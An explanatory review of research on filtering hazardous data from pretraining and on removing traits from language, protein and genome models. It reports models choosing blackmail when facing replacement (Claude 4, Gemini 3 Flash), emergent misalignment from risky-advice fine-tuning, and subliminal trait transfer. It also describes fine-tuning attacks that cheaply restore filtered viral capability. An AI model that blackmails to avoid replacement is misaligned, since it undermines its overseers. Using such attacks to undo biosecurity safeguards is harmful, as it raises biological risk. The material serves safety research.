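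The biology questions come from high-school and college exams, which cover material only loosely related to medicine. DETER did more damage to knowledge of biology closer to medicine. Glarou and Jaggi grouped eight subjects on the preprint server bioRxiv as adjacent to medicine, including microbiology, immunology and neuroscience. At every model size, the loss rose more on these preprints than on any other biology test. This matters more than the exam results because a developer filtering out weapons knowledge would probably want to keep most of microbiology.

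In the smallest model, suppression was hardly selective. In one run with 113 million parameters, the loss on the remaining biology preprints rose by 0.57 and the loss on PubMed papers by 0.47. Document removal alone had the same problem at that size. Larger models separated medicine from biology much better.

The strongest evidence for suppressing knowledge during pretraining comes from a comparison of 521-million-parameter models. Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the same medical pages after pretraining, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on harmless text. Restoring that model's medical knowledge took 1.06 times as much medical text as restoring it in a model trained with document removal alone. For DETER, which suppresses the knowledge during pretraining, the factor was 13.5, with about the same increase in general loss.

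The ordinary steps seem to let DETER train much harder against hazardous text before general performance suffers. Before the attack, PubMed loss was 0.47 above the unfiltered model's with gradient ascent after pretraining and 11.1 above it with DETER. If the vocabulary is about as large as Rathi and Radford's, the DETER model was almost certainly worse than guessing evenly among all tokens, which would give a loss of 11.5.

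Suppression this strong might leak information. If a model reliably gives the true answer a lower probability than the false ones, an attacker could choose the least probable answer. That wouldn't work if suppression lowers the probability of true and false medical answers alike. Glarou and Jaggi report the loss on correct answers but not how the model ranks them against wrong ones, so their results don't show which of these happens.

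### Larger models and later starts

DETER's advantage grew with model size. The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed text each model needed to match the unfiltered one.

| Parameters | Document removal | Token removal | RMU after document removal | DETER | DETER relative to document removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
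| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

The larger models also trained on more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter. As a share of pretraining, the attack on DETER shrank from 0.017% in the smallest model to 0.010% in the largest, while the attack on document removal shrank about twelvefold. DETER's resistance to attack therefore roughly kept pace with the growth in training, but document removal's fell far behind.

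Glarou and Jaggi also tried starting the suppression steps after 60% of pretraining. They kept the total number of suppression steps the same by taking one every 20 ordinary steps, and adjusted the strength so that general loss stayed about the same. The late start made the models harder to restore, raising the factor over document removal from 3.1 to 3.7 at 113 million parameters, from 4.1 to 6.8 at 224 million and from 13.5 to 16.0 at 521 million. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering loses most of its effect when it starts late, because here the medical documents were missing from the start and only the suppression began late.

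However, a late start did more damage to performance on biology questions. At 521 million parameters, it raised the loss on them by 1.02 over the unfiltered model, compared with 0.70 for suppression from the start. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training a model's representations of medicine are still mixed up with those of other subjects, so gradient ascent damages features the model uses for those subjects too. Larger models may separate the subjects sooner, which would explain why an early start works better for them.

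The extra resistance may also come from how concentrated the suppression is. A control run at 113 million parameters took a suppression step every 20 steps from the beginning and reached a factor of only 2.8, so frequent steps alone don't explain the benefit. But its suppression steps used 2.2 times the ordinary learning rate to keep general loss level, compared with 3.8 times for the late start. The late suppression was therefore almost twice as intense while it lasted, and intensity near the end of training could matter more than when suppression starts.

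No run stopped the suppression before pretraining ended, so it's unclear how long the effect survives ordinary training. It lasts through the 50 training steps between suppression steps, or about 16 million tokens. An attacker could train on harmless text for much longer before adding any medical text. O'Brien and colleagues undid circuit breaking by training on Wikipedia articles alone, and the same test on a DETER model would show whether its suppression is more robust.

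### Alternatives to gradient ascent

Glarou and Jaggi compared gradient ascent with six other objectives at 113 million parameters and found that it gave the best balance between resistance and general loss. Two of the other six use the uniform distribution, and a third trains the model to match an earlier copy of itself. None of the six trains the model on randomly sampled tokens.

The other three objectives were:

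- **Truncated gradient ascent**, which stops pushing once the true token's probability falls below that of a uniform prediction.
- **Local entropy**, which pulls the 5,000 highest scores toward the average score.
- **Small-model distillation**, in which the model imitates a smaller one with 61 million parameters, usually trained on the filtered text.

Truncated gradient ascent is especially relevant to noise because it lowers the true token's probability only as far as a uniform target would. Full gradient ascent did better, so some of its resistance probably comes from lowering the probability further. Another explanation, from Glarou and Jaggi, is that the other objectives also specify what the model should predict in place of the medical token, while gradient ascent leaves that to ordinary training.

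The evidence against uniform targets is weak. The researchers tested gradient ascent at four strengths, one uniform objective at two, and the other at only one, and they fine-tuned each model only once. The strength settings also aren't comparable across objectives, because the objectives produce gradients of different sizes. A uniform target might have done better at a higher strength.

Glarou and Jaggi also tested suppression without removing any documents first, which resembles noise targets in that the medical text stays in the corpus. At 113 million parameters, this made the model's medical knowledge harder to restore, but the tradeoff against general loss was considerably worse than when suppression was combined with document removal. Ordinary training steps were teaching the same material that the suppression steps opposed. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that a larger model might have enough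 capacity to learn from both kinds of steps and keep its medical knowledge despite the suppression.

Restricting gradient ascent to the medical tokens on each page reduced the damage to biology performance somewhat but weakened resistance. The advantage in resistance over document removal fell from a factor of 3.1 to 2.9 or 2.4, depending on how the researchers chose the tokens. About 71% of the tokens in pages like their negative examples are medical, so using whole pages wastes little training on other text. But if a microbiology paper had only one hazardous paragraph, gradient ascent on the whole paper would train the model mostly against harmless science.

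### Two estimates for token removal

Glarou and Jaggi needed about 2.2 times as much medical text to restore the lost capability in their largest model with token removal as in their model with document removal. Rathi and Radford needed about 8.7 times as much at 1.8 billion parameters.

Model size explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, token removal's advantage grew from 1.3 to 2.2 as the models became nine times larger. Extending that trend to 1.8 billion parameters gives about 2.5. Even extending the steeper rise between their two largest models gives only about 2.9, and that steeper rise may be partly due to a stricter token filter for the largest model.

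The filtering rates don't easily explain this either. Rathi and Radford's document filter flagged 18% of documents, and Glarou and Jaggi removed a similar share, documents holding 20% of the tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's token filter hid 20% of tokens at the largest size, although hiding 9% would have given the best F1. Such a strict filter should make token removal harder to undo, which would widen its advantage.

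The two studies also used RMU differently. Rathi and Radford applied it to an ordinary model that had learned medicine, whereas Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model trained without the medical documents. This explains why RMU was easier to undo than document removal in the first study and harder in the second. This difference does not affect the factors of 8.7 and 2.2, which compare only token removal and document removal.

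The training algorithm is a better candidate. Rathi and Radford used AdamW for both pretraining and the attack, while Glarou and Jaggi used a newer optimizer, Muon, for most of the weights. At 113 million parameters, restoring a model trained with document removal took 0.27 million tokens with AdamW and 0.13 million with Muon. They don't give a figure for token removal with AdamW, so it is unknown how the optimizer affects token removal's advantage.

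The choice of test text may also affect the results. Rathi and Radford removed tokens unrelated to medicine from their medical test papers. If they also evaluated the attacks on this filtered text, their measure gave more weight to medical words, which a model trained with token removal has never received as input. Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on whole papers, including ordinary words.

Small attacks are hard to compare precisely because each fine-tuning step in both studies used 40,960 tokens. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, the protection from document removal therefore lasted only two or three steps, and the protection from token removal lasted between five and six. One step more or less for document removal would change the ratio between them considerably. Both studies support the claim that token removal resists relearning better than document removal, but they don't establish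 how much better.

### How much medicine comes back

The 2.09 million tokens that the attacker needed to match the PubMed loss under DETER are also few in absolute terms, equal to about 51 steps of fine-tuning or a few hundred medical papers. If the suppression steps used batches of the ordinary size, the developer trained against about 410 million tokens of medical text, nearly 200 times as many as the attacker used.

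An attacker could match that loss without recovering the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi tested this in models of up to 521 million parameters by measuring each model's loss on medical questions when its PubMed loss matched the unfiltered model's. The table gives the results for the largest of these models, relative to the unfiltered model before any fine-tuning.

| Method | Medical questions before the attack | Medical questions at the match | General questions at the match |
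|---|---|---|---|
| Document removal | +1.37 | +1.54 | +0.15 |
| Token removal | +2.64 | +2.34 | +0.31 |
| RMU after document removal | +5.35 | +1.63 | +0.16 |
| DETER | +5.33 | +2.32 | +0.71 |

After the fine-tuning attack, the model with document removal predicted PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered model did, but it was slightly worse at medical questions than before. The fine-tuning had probably taught it the style of medical papers and very little medicine. The factor of 20 at one billion parameters therefore reflects how long two models take to adapt to a style of writing at least as much as how long they take to learn a subject.

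By this point, most of DETER's extra protection on the medical questions had gone. The gap between its loss and that of document removal had fallen from 3.96 before the attack to 0.78. The remaining gap may overstate how much medical knowledge is missing, because DETER's loss on general questions was also 0.56 above document removal's by then, perhaps because the longer attack had made the model worse at short questions of any kind. Fine-tuning the unfiltered model on the same papers would show how much of the loss comes from the change of format.

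Comparing models after the same amount of fine-tuning is more useful than comparing each at its own match, because an attacker wouldn't stop at the match. Token removal looks better when compared at the match. After 0.18 million tokens, it had almost the same medical question loss as DETER had after 1.58 million, with much less damage to performance on general questions.

Glarou and Jaggi extended the attack on their two largest models to 8 million and 16 million tokens. DETER stayed above document removal on medical questions throughout, by a wider margin in the billion-parameter model. Token removal caught up with DETER by the end at both sizes, sooner in the larger model. After 16 million tokens, DETER therefore had no advantage over token removal on medical questions, despite its ninefold advantage in PubMed tokens. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with about 300 million tokens,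 and neither DETER nor token removal has faced a comparably long attack in these experiments.

Glarou and Jaggi propose combining token removal with DETER but have not tested the combination. It is a natural next step because the two methods act on different text. Token removal hides the medical words scattered through otherwise harmless pages, which DETER's document filter leaves in place. DETER uses the most medical pages, which the filter has removed from the training text, to make the subject harder to learn later.

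## Removed virus data in protein and genome models

Developers also filter the training data of models that work on proteins or DNA instead of text. Biologists write a protein as a sequence of amino acids in a 20-letter alphabet, and a genome as a sequence in a four-letter one. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters from the rest of the sequence, while a genome model typically learns to predict the next letter of DNA. To do this well, a model has to learn which combinations of letters occur in nature, so its probabilities give some indication of which mutations would damage a protein. The same ability might help someone find mutations that make a virus more dangerous.

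Each training sequence comes from a database whose records name the organism, so a developer can remove every sequence from a family of viruses without a trained classifier. Like document removal, this excludes the whole sequence, including any parts unrelated to disease. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, published in *Nature* in 2026, introduces a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

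Protein and genome models are usually open-weight and much smaller than leading language models, which makes them easy to modify. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly.

### Protein models of five sizes

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., October 2026) reports the most complete test so far. The researchers, several from the UK AI Security Institute, trained 23 models from scratch using the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens, one per amino acid.

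The full collection held 49.5 million proteins. One filter removed all 435,000 viral proteins, or 0.9% of the total. The strictest filter also removed 1.9 million proteins from other organisms because they resembled viral ones. A narrower filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the narrowest removed only those from viruses that infect humans.

Maiwald and colleagues tested how well the models could predict hidden amino acids, rank mutations by their effect on a protein, and identify which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds. They compared each model's mutation ranking with laboratory measurements using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The table shows how the filter that removed all viral proteins changed the results on viral proteins.

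| Parameters | Change in loss | Change in mutation correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

The damage to mutation ranking was statistically significant only in the two largest models. Precision on the folding task fell by 2.8 percentage points at 3 billion parameters. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, and precision on the folding task rose slightly in the largest models. Collateral damage was therefore close to zero, which no text filter in the earlier experiments achieved on neighbouring subjects.

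Removing virus data does more damage in larger models because unfiltered models improve faster on viruses as size increases. From the smallest model to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and 0.071 in the filtered ones. Both improved by about 0.23 on non-viral mutations. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern in medical text.

The effect is still modest. A rise of 0.173 in the loss means the largest model typically gives the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower. With the strictest filter, the probability is about 23% lower. The model kept most of its ability to predict viral proteins, presumably because viral and cellular proteins share the same chemistry.

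The damage was also very uneven. At 3 billion parameters, a single virus family accounted for about 78% of the increase in loss among the families with enough test sequences to measure. The unfiltered models predicted this family best, so filtering could raise their loss on it the most. Proteins from viruses on official biosecurity control lists made up 15% of the test sequences but, at 650 million parameters, less than 6% of the increase. Filtering had little effect on these proteins, mainly because the unfiltered model was already poor at predicting them.

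Narrow filters were surprisingly effective. At 650 million parameters, removing only human-infecting viruses raised the viral loss by 0.102. The strictest filter removed 42 times as many proteins and raised it by 0.161. The effect of the narrow filters was mostly limited to the virus families they removed.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training stopped, so longer training would probably increase the effect.

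### What it costs to undo the filter

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, until the loss matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the cost for models with the strictest filter, assuming $4 an hour for an H100, a processor common in AI data centers. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| Parameters | Computation, in exaFLOPs | Approximate cost |
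|---|---|---|
| 8 or 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 |

The ranges reflect how often the researchers tested the models. Restoring the ability to rank mutations cost less, at about $16 to $24 for the largest model. Recovery also slightly increased the loss on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 at 650 million parameters.

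Even these prices overstate the protection against the viruses that matter most. The figures for the middle model sizes come from a test group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, on which performance took relatively long to recover. At 650 million parameters, performance on proteins from most of the viruses on the control lists recovered for about $4 to $6, and on those from other human-infecting viruses for $2 or less. The researchers also used the same learning rate throughout, whereas Rathi and Radford searched for the fastest one, so an attacker who did the same might pay less.

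The restored model appears to be a full substitute for an unfiltered one. Maiwald and colleagues trained both models further on laboratory measurements of mutations. On viral proteins left out of that training, the two models' correlations were then within 0.001 of each other.

In a related test, the filtered and unfiltered models both received further training using only measurements from non-viral proteins. The filtered model's correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, a gain equal to 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model improved too, so the gap narrowed only from 0.116 to 0.091. Most of the filtered model's gain therefore came from getting better at ranking mutations in general, and only a small part from making up for the missing viruses.

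### Two tests of a released model

Maiwald and colleagues could compare filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. Two earlier studies of Evo 2 had no unfiltered version to compare against, because the model's makers never released one. Those studies therefore show what fine-tuning adds to a filtered model but not how much the filter had taken away.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) collected 122 genomes of harmful viruses that infect humans. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on 110 of them and kept 12 for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on 181 genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. The table shows each model's median perplexity. Guessing evenly among the four letters of DNA would give a perplexity of 4.

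| Version of Evo 2 | The 110 genomes | The 12 test genomes |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

Before fine-tuning, the model predicted these genomes barely better than chance. Fine-tuning helped a great deal on the 110 genomes used for training but only slightly on the other 12, so much of the improvement probably came from memorisation. On the test genomes, the difference from the control was not statistically significant.

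Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify mutations that help a virus escape antibodies, using a virus absent from both the pretraining and fine-tuning data. The score was the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above another mutation, so guessing would score 50%. The model fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses scored 59%, while the original and the control did no better than guessing. A specialised tool scored about 80%. The fine-tuned model had therefore learned something that applied to an unseen virus, but a better tool for this task already exists.

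Because their computing power was limited, Black and colleagues let the model read only 4,096 letters of DNA at once, instead of a million. They warn that their results may therefore understate what fine-tuning can restore.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found faster recovery in the same version of Evo 2. Their BioRiskEval tests cover predicting viral sequences, ranking mutations and estimating virulence, the severity of the disease a virus causes.

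Wei and colleagues tested how far fine-tuning carries over to viruses missing from the attacker's data. When they withheld one species and fine-tuned on its close relatives, it took less than one hour on a single H100 for the model to predict the withheld species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its pretraining. Predicting the withheld viruses was much harder when they withheld a whole genus, the next larger grouping. Longer fine-tuning lowered perplexity by about 20% in one case, but not to the level for harmless DNA, and had no significant effect in the other.

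Fine-tuning for 29 processor-hours raised the average correlation on viral mutations from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an ESM-2 model trained without a filter. The fine-tuning would cost about $116 at the price Maiwald and colleagues assume.

### Knowledge left inside the model

Wei and colleagues also looked for knowledge in Evo 2 before any fine-tuning by training linear probes on its activations, using a sample of laboratory measurements. On viral mutations, a probe reached a correlation of 0.159, almost as high as that of the model's own predictions after 29 hours of fine-tuning. For virulence, a probe trained on only 37 examples reached 0.46 on the remaining 332, all strains of one virus. Fine-tuning on more sequences of that virus lowered the model's perplexity a lot but improved the probe by only about 5%.

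As a check, the researchers ran the same probes on Llama 3.1 8B, a text model not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 did 53% better on mutations and 77% better on virulence, so Llama's correlations were about 0.10 and 0.26. A probe can therefore get more than half of Evo 2's result by fitting patterns in the labelled examples, even with a model that presumably has no information about viral genetics, and only the rest is evidence of what Evo 2 had learned. The comparison with ESM-2 also favours the probe, because the probe learned from 5,600 measurements while ESM-2 ranked the mutations without any.

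Some useful signal seems to remain after filtering. A model that has learned how genes work in bacteria, plants and animals has also partly learned how viral genes work. Removing more viruses wouldn't fix this, because the signal comes from the non-viral data rather than from viral sequences the filter missed.

Wei, Siegel and Henderson's summary of the research, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, says that Evo 2's correlations of around 0.2 on mutations are far too low for reliable malicious use.

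### Is the protection weaker than in text?

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered text models withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, whereas the protein models recovered completely. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run on a text model would cost only about $50 if the attacker already had the text, which is within the range of costs for their own largest model.

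The protein filter even looks stronger than the text filter when the data needed to undo it is measured as a share of pretraining. Restoring the largest protein model took between 0.8 and 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.25% to 0.4% of its pretraining, compared with less than 0.06% in the attack on the text models. The comparison is rough because a protein token is a single amino acid, which holds less information than a piece of a word. The main difference is in how much performance came back, and it has several possible explanations.

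Small model size is the best-tested explanation for the low cost. In the ESM-2 study, the cost rose from a few cents to tens of dollars as the models grew. Larger models learned more from each fine-tuning step, but they had a wider gap to close, so they needed more tokens overall. Rathi and Radford found that larger text models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining. The results may differ because Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same amount of data, while larger text models usually train on more. Size can't fully explain the low cost, because the Evo 2 model in both studies is about as large as the text models of O'Brien and colleagues.

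Easy access to data is a plausible reason, though none of the studies tested it directly. Viral sequences are in public databases, already labelled and in a uniform format, so an attacker can assemble a good collection without understanding it. O'Brien and colleagues expected collecting suitable text to be the main obstacle in their setting. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimate because most of the data is public. An attacker also needs some skill in machine learning, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* treats language models' help with removing safeguards as a separate risk. It concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse of protein and genome models but does not block it.

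The evidence on shared biology is mixed. Shared biology would explain why filtered models still predict viral proteins fairly well and why fine-tuning on close relatives restored performance on a withheld species. However, fine-tuning helped less across genera, and the narrow ESM-2 filters had little effect on the families they left in. A model apparently learns a good deal about a virus from its near relatives and much less from distant ones. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging for data controls, since an attacker without sequences from the relevant family couldn't easily substitute others. Such controls would have to apply to data that isn't already public.

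The choice of measure also affects how quickly a filtered model appears to recover, but probably differently for proteins than for text. In Glarou and Jaggi's work on medical text, models matched the unfiltered loss long before they recovered on medical questions. In the largest protein models, the ability to rank mutations returned before the loss did, so the small amount of training needed to recover isn't an artefact of measuring loss. The target was low, though, because ESM-2 is relatively poor at viral proteins even without a filter. A model that had learned more about viruses might be harder to match.

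A model can also contain useful information about data on which its loss is high. *Beyond Nativeness*, a study of viral proteins in the ESM models, found that a linear classifier could identify these proteins from the models' internal states better than perplexity and simple sequence features would allow. A developer who checks only perplexity could overestimate what a filter has removed.

### Filtering single letters

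Token-level methods would be easy to implement in a protein model. ESM-2's training procedure selects 15% of the positions in each protein, hides most of them, and computes the loss only at the selected positions. A developer could apply loss masking by never selecting a flagged position, or token removal by always hiding it and leaving it out of the loss.

Deciding what to flag would be much harder. Unlike most web pages, a viral protein belongs entirely to the forget domain, and its database label covers the whole sequence. No amino acid is hazardous by itself, and its effect often depends on others far away in the chain. A finer filter would need labels for the positions that make a virus dangerous, and a list of those positions would itself be hazardous information.

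Token filtering would also help less with protein models than with text models. In text, it preserves the harmless parts of a document, but removing whole viral proteins barely reduced the ESM-2 models' performance on other proteins. Part of token filtering's apparent strength in text came from unfamiliar medical vocabulary, and that part would disappear because viral and cellular proteins use the same 20 letters. A finer filter would probably be most useful for a genome model, because animal genomes contain stretches of DNA left behind by ancient viruses. Loss masking could skip those stretches and keep the rest of the genome.

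In theory, noise targets might work better on sequences than on text. By Peng and Jin's formula, the true label is no longer the most probable once the share of wrong labels exceeds 95% for amino acids or 75% for DNA, compared with almost 100% for text. A filter could therefore miss some sequences without making the true letter the most probable. The calculation doesn't cover relearning, which was the weak point of near-uniform targets in medical text.

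*Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) instead describes a way to control a finished model while it is in use. It starts from the finding that fine-tuning a protein model on a particular group of organisms can lead it to generate toxic proteins, even if that wasn't the purpose. Like a monitor, this control works only while the model's weights stay private.

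## Removing traits instead of knowledge

A model can learn a hazardous fact only if the training data contains that fact or something that implies it, so a filter can search for it. A trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as flattering users, naming the owl as a favourite animal, or resorting to blackmail in a test where the model faces replacement. A model can have such a trait without having trained on any example of it. Anthropic considered three explanations for why Claude 4 chose blackmail in that test: training on good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged it, other training data might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have had gaps, which deleting text can't fix.

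Removing a trait also differs from removing knowledge because a model always has to behave in some way. A model that never learned a fact can't state it, but if a developer deletes every example of a bad response to some situation, the rest of the training data still determines how the model responds.

### Ranking documents by influence

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee tried to remove behaviours that a model picks up in supervised fine-tuning, when it trains on example prompts and answers. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the data its makers had used. They chose seven behaviours that had become more common, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

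For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee scored every document by how much it seemed to contribute. In one method, the language model Gemini 3 Flash read the documents and judged them. Others compared the model's activations on a document with its activations when it shows the behaviour. The most elaborate method estimates influence from gradients:

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document, q is an answer that shows the behaviour, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. Without H, the formula measures how closely the two gradients align. If they point the same way, a training step on z also makes q more probable. The matrix H corrects for the curvature of the loss. It has an entry for every pair of weights, far too many to compute, so Rosser and Lee approximated it with EK-FAC.

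Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% or 25% of documents, repeated the fine-tuning, and compared the result with removing as many documents at random. For every behaviour except refusal, targeted removal generally worked no better than random removal. About 0.2% of the documents contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing fifty times that many did not change how often the model called users' feelings valid. They also deleted every bold mark from the training data, but the model used bold in just as many answers.

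Results from training on coding problems alone help to explain this. All the behaviours except refusal appeared, though bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the behaviours were already in the model as parts of an assistant persona, which almost any assistant-like training data brings out. The model seems to have learned refusal from particular documents. When they trained on the coding problems plus the documents ranked highest for refusal, refusals came back.

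One weakness is that the light fine-tuning produced a poor assistant, which gave usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released OLMo model and 14.5% before fine-tuning. Some of the measured change in behaviour may therefore come from the model giving usable answers more often. When Rosser and Lee started the original model's reasoning with "Okay," and counted only usable answers, the gap disappeared for some behaviours without any training.

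### Filtering harmful advice

The ranking methods work when the cause is known. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful answer, such as risky financial advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and used each method to remove half of the total.

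| Removal method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Filtering is much harder when all the data is harmful. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same size of OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The influence ranking is clearly informative, but a developer who used it to filter the data would still have a badly misaligned model.

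Removing examples can fail to remove a trait because the remaining examples are enough to teach it. Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of the examples, or about 295, produced at least as much misalignment as the full set. In Rosser and Lee's experiment, the probe left more than 1,400 risky examples in the data, but they had little effect, probably because they were mixed with three times as many harmless conversations. *Concept Influence* (2026) also found that filtering out the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced an "evil" trait, in experiments that included datasets of mixed harmful and harmless text. How well removal works may depend less on how the examples are ranked than on what the model learns from the remaining data.

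### Dropping answers and replacing them

A developer can also keep a prompt and replace the answer. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers published in June 2026, compares this with dropping the prompt. It covers three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: the model sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, blackmails in a contrived test, and expresses negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it's wrong.

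The researchers took 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different models' answers to them. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when the answers came from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were OLMo's original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Further tests with answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 confirmed that these traits depend largely on which model wrote the answers.

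They then changed only a small group of prompts. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either answer involved role-play.

| Chosen prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | OLMo's answers | Present |
| OLMo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Almost unchanged |

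The chosen prompts could therefore cause the trait. Replacing their answers removed it, but deleting the prompts did almost nothing. A replacement answer from another model shows how to treat a document from 2026 without doubting the date, whereas after a deletion the model still learns the trait from Gemini's other answers.

The researchers considered several explanations for why deletion fails:

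- **Mild examples:** the filter misses weak versions of the trait, which generalise to stronger ones.
- **Hidden signals:** the answers carry the trait in a form unrelated to their meaning.
- **Persona:** the model infers what sort of assistant would write all of these answers, and adopts that assistant's other traits too. It may have learned the persona in pretraining or work it out from the fine-tuning data.
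- **Prompts:** the fine-tuning prompts don't settle how to behave in the test, so the model falls back on pretraining, or certain prompts have odd effects whatever the answers are.
- **Pretraining:** the trait is fixed before fine-tuning, and no fine-tuning data of this kind would change it.

Changing the answers affected date confusion and blackmail, which counts against the last two explanations. A single "Gemini" persona is also unlikely, because negative emotion, unlike the other two traits, weakened when the prompts changed and hardly depended on who wrote the answers. The experiments don't distinguish between mild examples and a more complicated persona. For blackmail, Google DeepMind suggests that the student learns a general readiness to role-play, which includes blackmail. Even Gemini's answers to 89 prompts involving refusals, less than 1% of the data, raised the blackmail rate.

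### Preferences carried by numbers

Subliminal learning is the clearest case of a trait with no passage to delete. A student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher to love, say, wolves, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
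2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about wolves.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

In one version with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The usual theoretical explanation is that when a student starts with the same weights as its teacher, a small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it.

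The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Transfer was strongest with medium-sized matrices and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the student's system prompt (its standing instructions) differed between training and testing. With no system prompt in the test, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. Pretraining adjusts all the weights and uses no system prompt, so this kind of transfer may matter less there.

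No list mentions an animal, but some numbers matter more than others. Earlier work identified divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) used these tokens and several influence estimates to compare loss masking with removing whole lists, testing three models with three animals each.

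Ranking individual tokens mostly separated influential from harmless data better than ranking whole lists, probably because averaging over a list hides a signal concentrated in a few tokens. For a Qwen student and a teacher with a preference for dogs, training on only the top-ranked 10% of tokens transferred as much of the preference as training on all the data. Masking the top-ranked tokens also reduced the preference faster than removing the top-ranked lists, although removing many lists eventually brought it lower. Ranking lists worked fairly well for Qwen, poorly for Llama, and hardly at all for OLMo except with the dog preference.

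Divergence tokens were the best guide overall, but finding them requires comparison teachers that differ only in the trait. Those teachers are hard to build if the developer doesn't know which trait to worry about. EK-FAC doesn't need them and was the most consistent alternative, but its success varied with the model and animal, and Weckbecker and colleagues could not explain why.

### When masking a word is not enough

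Masking a word during training does not always stop a student model from learning its teacher's preference for that word. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) fine-tuned a teacher to favour a word such as "seven", then trained a student on prompts of random tokens to match the teacher's probabilities for every token except that word. On ordinary prompts, the student's probability for the masked word still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5. For ten brand names, the average reached 0.40.

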